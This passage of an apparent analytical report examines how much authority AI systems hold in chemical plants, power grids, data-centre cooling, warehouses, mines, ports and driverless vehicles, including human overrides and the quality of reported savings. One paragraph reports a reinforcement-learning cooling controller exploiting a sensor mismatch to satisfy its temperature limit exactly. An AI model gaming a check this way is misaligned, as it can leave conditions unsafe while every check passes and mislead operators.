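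Most other agents on the factory floor have less authority. IoT Analytics describes a pair of agents from the software companies Cognite and Tulip. Cognite's agent identifies a fault, and Tulip's turns the diagnosis into instructions for a worker. At PepsiCo, agents monitor live data from the shop floor, trace problems to particular machines and recommend corrections to operators. IoT Analytics found that human approval remains a core requirement in industry, because a bad decision can stop production or damage equipment.

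### Advice, pilots and announcements

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses AI to advise operators at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. Conventional simulations of these processes are too slow for daily decisions, so its engineers ran more than a million in advance and built fast models from the results. Within seconds, the models recommend operating conditions intended to use the least energy while keeping the product within specification. One application is the distillation that separates 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use there fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received a dashboard based on the model in late 2024.

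Operators review the recommendations before changing any settings. Evonik is developing automatic transfer to the control system, which would remove that review unless the company keeps an approval step. The 6 per cent is a result for the model and the operators together, and it does not show how many recommendations the operators rejected. Evonik would need to know that before automating the transfer.

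At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the US automation company Honeywell is piloting an assistant that warns operators of trouble in the delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residues until they break down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine reports that the system has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm, which is long enough for an operator to act. The preliminary results don't include how many false warnings the system gave or how many alarms it missed, so they don't show how reliable it is.

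Honeywell also took part in a trial at the Ruwais site of Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) described it in January as a completed proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" in a live production environment. The results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent and cut operating costs by up to 15 per cent, but these figures are projections. WAM's report does not specify what the AI controlled or whether operators approved its actions. Borouge has not yet put the technology into full-scale operation.

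Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are at an earlier stage. On 21 October 2026 they announced plans for edge agents that would monitor control systems, support cybersecurity and optimise energy use, according to Chemical Processing. An agent can monitor a control system without changing any settings, but optimising energy use may involve changing setpoints, depending on how much authority the companies give the agents.

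### What a before-and-after figure can establish

| Site | Decision and pace | AI's authority | Override or fallback | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadhili | Control of acid gas removal; pace not stated | Closed loop | Interlocks; operators can apparently intervene | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Yokogawa, the supplier |
| Yokkaichi | Opening of two valves; operators had adjusted them every 10–15 minutes | Closed loop | Staff can stop the AI; interlocks and emergency shutdown | 40% less steam | Yokogawa and ENEOS, the owner |
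| Craft Bank | Schedule of fermentation temperatures | Advice | Brewmaster sets temperatures | 28% shorter fermentation | The brewer, in Control Global |
| New Belgium | A centrifuge parameter, when a reading leaves its limits | Alone up to 10%, then approval | Operator receives a notice | None | Dell, in IoT Analytics |
| Evonik | Operating conditions; recommendations within seconds | Advice | Operators review each change | 6% less daily steam | Evonik's researchers, in Chemical Processing |
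| Port Arthur | Warnings, on average 12 minutes before an alarm | Advice | Operators decide | Five events forecast | BIC Magazine, on the companies' pilot |
| Borouge | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Potential" for up to 20% more efficiency | Borouge, in WAM |

Companies that supplied the systems or run the plants reported every saving in the table. It is harder to tell how much of a saving the AI caused than to measure the saving itself. Owners know their own steam bills, and there is no particular reason to doubt the meter readings.

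Steam use also depends on the weather, the feed, the production rate and the condition of the equipment, and any of these can change between the "before" and "after" measurements. Evonik's figure is for daily steam, which also falls when the column processes less feed, so steam per tonne of product would be more informative. The Yokkaichi trial continued across a maintenance shutdown, and maintenance alone can save steam, for instance by removing deposits from heat exchangers. Engineers also pay more attention to a unit during a long project, and they may find improvements that would have worked without AI.

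These explanations could plausibly account for a saving of 5 or 6 per cent, but they are much less likely to account for 40 per cent at a plant that ran through both winter and summer. Yokogawa measures that 40 per cent against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The comparison is with manual control of a column that the company picked because it was difficult, so a well-tuned unit elsewhere has less steam to save.

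A better test would switch the AI on for a random half of the days and compare steam use with it on and off. If daily steam use varies by 10 per cent (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the AI, a 6 per cent saving measured over 23 days on and 23 days off would be about twice its standard error, assuming that the days are independent. Neighbouring days usually resemble each other, so a real test would need to be longer. At Yokkaichi, operators would also have to work the valves by hand on half of the days, which the plant may not accept. The alternative is to agree on a formula before the AI starts that predicts steam use from the feed, output and weather. An outside party would then compare the predictions with the meter readings.

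Operating experience is a much weaker guide to safety than to energy savings, because savings appear every day and serious failures are rare. Yokogawa reported no problems in almost a year at Yokkaichi. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a year without one is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. The column would have to run for 30 years without a failure before experience alone could show that failures happen less than once a decade.

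## Power grids, batteries and cooling systems run by AI

In the energy sector, AI's authority depends mostly on how long a decision can wait and how far a mistake would spread. Protective relays trip within milliseconds, too fast for human approval, but they don't need AI because they follow fixed rules that engineers can test beforehand. Control-room staff decide whether to take a healthy line out of service, because that decision can usually wait for a second opinion and a mistake may overload neighbouring lines. Buying balancing energy, charging batteries and cooling large buildings fall between these extremes. These decisions recur every few minutes, and software now makes many of them without approval.

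### Switzerland's balancing autopilot

Generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep a grid's frequency steady, at 50 hertz in Europe. When they differ, Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage network, pays power stations or large consumers to make up the difference. Swissgrid (2025) divides this control energy into primary, secondary and tertiary by how quickly it must be available. Primary control starts automatically, as Swissgrid's *Swiss control power markets* explains, but control-room staff long decided when to use slower reserves and how much to buy.

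Since May 2025 an AI system, the Optimizer Autopilot, has made most of those decisions. According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for market participants, a machine-learning model trained on two years of data forecasts the coming imbalance. A conventional optimiser then picks the cheapest mix of three products, listed here in rising order of average cost: replacement reserves, "manual" restoration reserves and automatic restoration reserves.

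The system started in May 2024 as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, because they doubted that a machine could improve on decades of practice and because using it took too much time. According to Swissgrid (2026), a team of interns came into the control room to help, which increased use of the tool until the automated version was ready. Operators now oversee the Autopilot and regularly check its results, which puts it on the fourth step of the ladder of authority, where the system acts while a person watches. Swissgrid does not describe how an operator would stop a purchase before it takes effect.

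By November 2025 the Autopilot was performing 96 per cent of activations. The other 4 per cent could be overrides, faults or situations that Swissgrid reserves for people, and another grid operator would need to know which. Swissgrid puts the average forecast error at 51 megawatts (MW), compared with 81 MW for human operators, and projects annual costs of €198 million instead of €256 million.

The forecast error is stronger evidence than the projected cost figure, because Swissgrid can compare every forecast with the imbalance that followed. Activations of secondary control energy fell by 22 per cent in the first ten months of 2025 from a year earlier, but Swissgrid (2026) credits the AI with only part of that drop, and solar forecasts also improved that year. *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, by Bult and Zumwald in the company's annual report, puts the savings so far at tens of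 millions of francs.

The savings come with some extra risk. Because its forecasts are better, the Autopilot buys more of the cheap reserves in advance and relies less on the expensive automatic ones. When a forecast is wrong, it has to buy energy in the opposite direction, and these counter-activations rose by about 10 per cent. Swissgrid accepts this risk because the approach is cheaper and the automatic reserves correct most errors. A bad purchase therefore usually costs money before it threatens the supply, but there is no similar protection against a wrong switching command.

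### Advice in other control rooms

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) also has AI agents in production, but they only advise. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western US and receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission equipment out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They flag anomalies and compare each request with past outages, and human reviewers then decide. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO. He gives processing times but no error rates, so his figures are little help in judging whether the agents miss dangerous combinations of outages, the most important mistake to avoid here.

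Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is at an earlier stage. In *The Volta programme*, NESO describes an optimiser for dispatch instructions to power stations, wind farms and batteries. It is designing the optimiser with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. The planned deliverables include a system architecture and a mock-up of the screens. The roadmap also includes shadowing in the control room, where a tool runs alongside the staff without controlling anything.

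Language models mostly work further from the equipment. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a US national laboratory's tool that uses an on-site model to analyse control-room alarms. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that set up and run simulations for transmission operators, and treats human oversight as a requirement under the EU's AI Act. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, would not let a language model calculate any grid quantities. In their design, the model chooses a conventional solver, and the result is shown only if it passes a separate check. They have tried this only on test cases and recorded data.

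### Batteries, solar pools and data centres

Battery dispatch suits automation because the problem is easy to write down. In each interval t, software chooses how much energy to charge, c, and discharge, d, given the price p:

maximise Σ pₜ · (dₜ − cₜ), while the stored energy stays between zero and the battery's capacity

Suppose a battery operator buys 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) at €40 per MWh and loses 15 per cent of the energy in storage. Selling the remaining 8.5 MWh at €120 per MWh brings in €1,020, against the €400 spent. If prices are known in advance, a conventional optimiser can calculate the most profitable schedule exactly. Machine learning helps forecast the prices. A poor forecast loses money, but it doesn't override the battery's own limits on current and temperature.

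A battery can also sell control energy, and the grid operator's software may then call on it. Most Swiss control energy comes from hydropower reservoirs, but Swissgrid is cutting the minimum offer from 5 MW to 1 MW to let in smaller suppliers, including batteries.

Smaller devices can take part by joining a virtual power plant, in which software runs many of them as one. Swissgrid tested this with 75 solar installations rated from 63 kilowatts (kW) to 4.9 MW. Six companies grouped them into pools and offered to reduce their output when the grid had too much power. By mid-August 2025, Swissgrid had activated the pools in 155 quarter-hours spread over 22 days. During one hour in June, they supplied more than 15 per cent of the tertiary control energy in use.

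Some pools reduced output by more than Swissgrid had requested, skipped the gradual ramps or had unstable communications. The pilot ran until June 2026, and Swissgrid concluded that integrating solar power this way is possible but challenging, and that forecasts and control still need work. Swissgrid describes bids, forecasts and control signals but mentions no learned model that decides how the panels respond, so virtual power plants can act without approval or AI.

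Data centres can adjust their consumption in a similar way. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran a London cluster of 96 AI chips, rated at 130 kW, for five days. The grid company National Grid and a research institute sent it 22 requests, some without warning. Each request specified a power target, a duration and how fast to ramp up or down. The software responded by capping the chips' power and delaying low-priority jobs. It used a predictive model, fitted to measurements of earlier jobs, to estimate how much power each step would save, and it chose which jobs to slow using priorities that people had set. Like the Swiss system, it combines learned prediction with conventional scheduling.

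The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets and ramp limits in those requests. One request replayed a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in Britain in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds. In other tests it kept its power 10 to 40 per cent lower for two to ten hours, while the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes an earlier trial in Phoenix that cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25 per cent for three hours.

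The London paper was written mostly by employees of Emerald AI, which supplies the software, and the jobs imitated customers' work. The scale was also tiny, since 30 per cent of 130 kW is 39 kW, about as much as 13 British kettles use.

### When many devices respond alike

British electricity demand surges when millions of people watching a big football match put the kettle on at half-time. Williams and colleagues replayed one such surge in London. Grid operators can prepare for a match because they know the schedule, but software can cause a similar surge at any hour if many devices respond to the same price or forecast.

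If 100,000 home batteries each charge at 5 kW half of the time, and their charging times are independent, their combined demand averages 250 MW. The standard deviation is only about 0.8 MW because the individual variations largely cancel out. If all the batteries start charging when the price drops below the same threshold, demand jumps from zero to 500 MW. For comparison, the imbalance of the whole Swiss power system exceeds roughly 500 to 630 MW, depending on the day of the week, only 1 per cent of the time.

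Every battery in this example stays within its own limits, so an action check on each device would accept every command. The limit has to apply to the group, for example as a cap on how fast the pool's total may change, or as random delays that spread out the start times. This is why the missing ramps in the Swiss solar pilot mattered. Devices that run the same supplier's model need such limits most, because the same inputs will tend to produce the same decision in all of them.

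Swissgrid expected a related problem when a new price for imbalances took effect in January 2026. The price encourages energy companies to deviate from their schedules when this helps the grid. For example, if the grid is 100 MW short, the Autopilot might buy 100 MW while a trading company responds to the same shortage by adding 80 MW. Each response is sensible on its own, but together they create an 80 MW surplus. If both then correct the surplus, the imbalance can swing back and forth.

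The Autopilot's original forecasting model could not predict this because it was trained on data from two years in which companies behaved differently. Swissgrid found that a model trained on recent data would do better when companies react, but worse the rest of the time. In November 2025 it proposed using a third model to combine the two forecasts, along with monitoring, alarms and joint training for staff. A change in market rules can therefore expose a model to conditions it wasn't trained on, even if no equipment has changed.

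### Google's cooling system

A bad control decision in a cooling plant overheats only the building it serves. This may be one reason AI began directly controlling cooling systems years before it did the same in grid balancing.

Google's AI for data centre cooling began by making recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to screen out recommendations that would break operating limits. At a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40 per cent. The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data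 Center* (2026) notes later criticism that the result was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible.

Google's operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, much as Swissgrid's staff did later, and asked whether the system could do it alone. By August 2018 it was controlling cooling directly at several sites. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

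1. The data centre sends its sensor readings to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions that break the operators' limits or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, and picks the most efficient of the rest.
4. The local control system checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

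If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, and operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. The program can run in the cloud because it works on a five-minute cycle, so it is not strictly edge AI. The final check and the fallback rules stay on site.

The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months, measured against each site's past performance. Google had kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result.

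### Trials in two commercial buildings

Google DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane later tested a similar system on a university campus and in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give far more detail than the Google announcements. Every five minutes the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It examined up to 100,000 combinations, and ten neural networks predicted the effects of each one. Where μ is the average of their predictions and σ measures their disagreement, the controller kept an action only if

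μ(limited quantity) + σ(limited quantity) ≤ limit

and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest value of μ(energy) + σ(energy). The more the networks disagreed, the further an action had to stay from the limit. In 5 per cent of decisions, the controller instead favoured promising actions that it was unsure about, in order to learn from them.

The controller was guaranteed to meet the 59 limits on its settings, since a program can check a number before sending it. Another 24 limits applied to measured results, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and meeting these depended on correct predictions. The controller met them most of the time, about as reliably as the conventional rules did.

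A person at the site had to switch on AI control. If the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, the plant returned to its conventional rules until a person switched the AI back on. The AI did run out of permitted actions, because some of the limits the building managers had written down contradicted each other, and nobody had needed to state them so exactly before.

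For three months, the AI and the conventional rules controlled each plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after every changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use complex. This design avoids most of the objections to the before-and-after savings figures from process plants. Trane had also tuned the conventional rules beforehand, so the AI was compared with a stronger baseline.

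However, both trials took place between seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The results may overstate the savings over a full year in a hot climate.

The controller also learned to use a mismatch between two temperature sensors. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45 °F. This saves energy safely if the pipe sensor is accurate, but if that sensor reads low, the water is too warm even though every check passes.

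### What has followed

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may be a form of predictive control, but Luo and colleagues call Google's algorithm similar to theirs. The label matters little to an operator, since in both systems neural networks predict the effects of possible actions and a search picks the best permitted one.

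Later work has been mainly in data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a reinforcement-learning controller in a working data centre in 2025. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports that adaptive AI controls save 900 MWh a year at one of the company's Frankfurt sites. FLUIX AI (2026) says its software controlled cooling on its own for several months at the TenHats data centre in Tennessee, within limits the operators set, and never breached the service agreement. The saving it reports, 0.4 MWh a day, is a model estimate rather than a measurement.

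Phaidra, whose head previously led DeepMind's energy team, works on temperature spikes in liquid-cooled AI chips. When the chips suddenly start a heavy job, the cooling lags behind and the temperature overshoots. Phaidra says its agent cut the overshoot by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned PID control, in tests on live systems at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. These spikes leave less time to send data to the cloud and receive a response than Google's five-minute cycle did.

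| Case | Decision and pace | AI's authority | Override or fallback | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Autopilot | Which reserves to buy; interval not stated | Closed loop | Operators watch and check results | Forecast error down 37%, projected costs down 23% | Swissgrid, the operator |
| Swiss solar pools | Output cuts, by quarter-hour | No AI described | Not stated | Over 15% of tertiary control energy in one hour | Swissgrid |
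| London cluster | Power caps and job delays, within seconds | Closed loop | Priorities protect critical jobs | All 200+ targets met | Williams and colleagues, mostly the supplier |
| CAISO | Review of outage requests, nightly | Advice | Reviewers decide | 500+ requests in under 8 minutes | Khuhro, for the supplier |
| Google data centres | Cooling settings, every 5 minutes | Closed loop | Local check, conventional rules, human override | About 30% better efficiency | Gamble and Gao, for the developer |
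| Two commercial buildings | 12 cooling settings, every 5 minutes | Closed loop | Automatic or manual return to conventional rules | 9% and 13% less energy | Luo and colleagues, the developers |
| TenHats | Cooling; pace not stated | Closed loop | Operators set the limits | 0.4 MWh a day, modelled | FLUIX AI, the supplier |

The cooling results are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Google measured against past performance, Luo and colleagues against freshly tuned rules on alternate days, and FLUIX AI against a model. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may not reliably predict what an operator can achieve at its own site.

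## Warehouses, trucks and mines where machines decide for themselves

A vehicle has to make some decisions much faster than Google's five-minute cooling cycle. If someone walks in front of a driverless truck, a computer on the truck must apply the brakes at once. Choosing where the truck loads next is less urgent, and a central system usually does it because it tracks all the other trucks. People or LLM agents may decide hours or days ahead which freight the truck carries and at what price.

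### Which of these decisions need the edge

A truck at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second. If its braking commands came from the cloud, the truck would travel 3 to 15 metres before the brakes received them, based on the round trip of 100 to 500 milliseconds that Rüb and Gerhards give. If the connection dropped for ten seconds, it would travel 290 metres. The systems for braking, steering and avoiding people therefore have to run on the vehicle. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel less than a metre during the same round trip, so the main reason to control its braking on board is that the connection can fail.

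Fleet decisions can usually wait a second or two, but they require a view of the whole site, which no single machine has. The natural place to make them is a server in the building or at the mine, which can still reach the machines if the internet fails. Booking freight doesn't need an edge computer, because an agent can reach carriers and customers at other companies only over an external network.

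### Warehouse fleets

Amazon has over a million robots in its warehouses and operates more robots than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* gives the same number for robots "developed, produced and deployed", which might include some that Amazon has since retired.

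Many of these robots carry whole shelving units to workers. Amazon built DeepFleet, a set of AI models, to coordinate their movements and prevent jams in the narrow aisles. The company says DeepFleet cut the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The paper *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four model designs trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots. One uses data from each robot's immediate neighbourhood, another treats the whole floor as an image, and the other two relate the robots to the floor layout in different ways.

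The paper tests how well the designs predict what the fleet will do. A good forecast lets a planner act before a jam forms, but the forecast's accuracy doesn't show how much time the planner saves, so Amazon's claim is the only evidence for the 10 per cent cut in travel time. Orders speed up by less than 10 per cent, because robots spend part of each job waiting or loading. If a robot is moving for 60 per cent of a job, cutting travel time by a tenth shortens the job by 6 per cent.

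A bad routing decision mostly costs time, provided that something else prevents collisions. For the older shelf carriers, that is mainly a floor that people stay off. Proteus, which Amazon introduced in 2022, was its first robot able to move freely near people, using its sensors to detect and avoid obstacles. (Robots can also affect safety through the pace of work, and a coalition of US unions has reported higher injury rates in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without.)

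The next version of Proteus will take instructions in ordinary language. A worker will say what needs moving, and the robot will work out the priority, route and timing. FreightWaves reports that Amazon is still testing this version in its labs and expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Priority is normally decided at the fleet level, because one robot can't compare the urgency of its job with that of another robot's. Amazon will need a rule for when two workers both say their carts are urgent.

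### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless trucks have operated in mines for much longer than on public roads. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining equipment, introduced the first commercial system in 2008 and has now commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. That truck carries 290 tonnes at a gold mine in Nevada. Komatsu's customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes with the system.

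Two other suppliers report larger fleets. The Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026). EACON claims over 2,500 automated trucks and 120 million kilometres, an average of about 48,000 kilometres per truck, in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, a converted fleet of 78 trucks has moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to the equipment maker Epiroc and the mine's operator in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

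These figures show that the technology works at scale, but tonnes and kilometres measure output. To judge safety, a mine operator would need to know how often the trucks hit something, stopped without cause or needed staff to step in. EACON's announcement gives none of these figures for its 120 million kilometres.

According to the announcement, six converted Komatsu trucks now work without safety drivers in the active pit of a gold mine in Western Australia. The supplier first tested the conversion and the software at another location, then started with the day shift only, which also trains the site's staff for the night shift. The announcement doesn't state how many people supervise the trucks. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) reports that mine operators elsewhere in Australia are redefining jobs and retraining workers as driverless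 fleets arrive.

*Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes how the industry is moving from driverless trucks to centrally coordinated fleets. EACON's system, for example, combines 360-degree sensors with real-time dispatching. The dispatcher can waste ten minutes by sending a truck to the wrong shovel, but it should not be able to make the truck drive through an obstacle, because the truck's own perception system has final control over its movement.

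### Ports

Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, divides the work the same way. Its driverless trucks carry containers between the quay and the stacks, among vehicles with human drivers. Laser scanners and cameras on each truck detect obstacles, while routing instructions arrive over the port's private 5G network. Fleetpoint's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100* reports a fleet of 100, which includes trucks the port has only just ordered from the supplier, Westwell.

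Most ports are at an earlier stage. Six driverless trucks began work this year at Hong Kong's Kwai Tsing terminals, according to The Standard's *HK debuts zero-emission autonomous truck fleet at Kwai Tsing terminals*. People still drive about 90 per cent of the trucks there. The driverless trucks slow down or stop automatically for obstacles and carry emergency stop rods. The operator plans to add more depending on how they perform, but has set no target.

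The German terminal company EUROGATE first tested in Wilhelmshaven whether driverless tractors from the Swiss firm Embotech worked at all, then started a second pilot in Hamburg. The Hamburg pilot measures throughput, availability and process stability in mixed traffic. Availability is a useful measure of safety features as well as profit, because a truck that often stops unnecessarily is safe, but staff may respond by loosening its limits.

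### Driverless freight on public roads

The US company Aurora has run commercial driverless freight in Texas since April 2025. Early in 2026 it had 30 self-driving trucks, but only 10 ran with nobody on board, according to Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. Many of the others carried a human observer because truck makers such as Paccar required one. By then Aurora had logged more than 250,000 driverless miles, and it described its safety record as perfect.

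Driverless trucks are commercially attractive because they save time. An Aurora truck drives the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours. A human driver must rest for 10 hours after 11 hours of driving, so the same trip takes about twice as long. Aurora has since announced a customer that will use its second-generation trucks on that route and between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border.

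Its targets far exceed what it has achieved so far. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports plans for 200 more driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. Competitors are also starting up, and Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

### Agents that book and reroute freight

An LLM agent that books freight works with quotes, emails and contracts. If a loaded truck breaks down, the agent could ask several carriers for a price, accept the best offer and tell the customer the new arrival time. It can do this in minutes from anywhere. None of the adoption surveys shows how many such agents can commit a company's money without approval.

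Mistakes here mainly cost money, and a program can check the most important limits exactly. It can refuse any booking above a set price or with a carrier that isn't on an approved list. It also needs a daily spending limit, because small bookings can add up, just as small changes to New Belgium's centrifuge could. No simple check can determine whether rerouting the load was sensible, so a company might require approval for anything it cannot cancel.

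The risk is greater when the booking agent can send a new destination to a driverless truck. The agent might find a well-paid load in a town where the maker has never tested the truck. The agent cannot judge the road, so the truck's own system must be able to reject the route, however profitable it is.

### Permitted conditions and safe stops

A driverless machine's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate, which can include places, speeds, weather, light and types of road. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses the industry's term "Level 4" for vehicles that can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. No vehicle can yet do this under all conditions.

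Aurora expanded the range of routes and conditions its trucks could handle with each software release. The first allowed daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later ones added night driving and the road west to El Paso, and the fourth extended the range of terrain and climate. EACON similarly moved from day shift to night shift.

Speed limits depend on how far the machine can see. Ignoring a safety margin, a vehicle needs this distance to stop:

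stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a haul truck at 40 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop. If dust cuts its view to 20 metres, it has to slow to 29 km/h to stop in time for a stationary obstacle. It has to detect an approaching vehicle from farther away, because both are moving.

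Fences, maps and site rules reduce what a machine's sensors have to detect. A mine's managers decide who enters the pit and can tell the dispatcher when they move a haul road. On a public road, a crew can close a lane overnight, and the vehicle can account for the closure only if someone has updated its map or its sensors recognise the cones. A rule that restricts the vehicle to certain conditions is then only as reliable as the vehicle's ability to detect that it has left them.

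Once a machine notices a problem, it has to stop somewhere safe. In a mine or a warehouse, it can usually stop on the spot because the site can halt other traffic. On a motorway that can cause a crash, so a truck has to reach the shoulder, where a human driver would get out and set up warning devices. Land Line reports that US regulators have granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead. Todd Spencer, the head of a US truckers' association, called this a relaxation of safety standards. Cab beacons come on at once and nobody has to walk along the road, but they don't warn other drivers as early as a device placed well behind the truck.

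Remote staff can help a vehicle that has stopped or cannot interpret its surroundings. The robotaxi company Waymo lets its cars contact a person for information in unusual situations. The person explains the scene, and the software keeps driving. This arrangement works while requests arrive one at a time. If one assistant covers 15 cars, each request takes two minutes, and a power cut makes all 15 cars request help at once, the last car waits 28 minutes. Waymo's cars have shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

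### Waymo's crash record

No operator of driverless trucks publishes safety data as detailed as Waymo's. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

Waymo made the analysis itself, from crash reports that it must file with the federal government and from police records of crashes by human drivers. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The comparison depends on several choices:

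- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74 per cent.
- **Place and time.** The human rate reflects the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, but not the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.
- **Drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.
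- **Roads.** The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and excludes freeways.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's record over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, it found 68 per cent fewer than for human drivers. It also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own result. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. These two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and years and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busier districts, but they show how much the results depend on the method.

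Waymo's cars also spend much of their time on slow streets. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of their crashes in the IIHS data happened where the speed limit was below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets is still solid, because the reduction is too large for any one of these choices to explain.

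IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish their mileage. Land Line reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California this year, but its cars may also have driven further than other companies' cars, so the count can't substitute for a rate.

### The freeway bar

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles amended Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets,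 but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, then resumed service later in the year. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

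Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, which is compatible with the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard". A car that drives past workers at speed without hitting anyone doesn't raise the injury rate. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and ignoring emergency closures. That count can't be converted into a rate without the distance driven, but it includes events that crash statistics miss.

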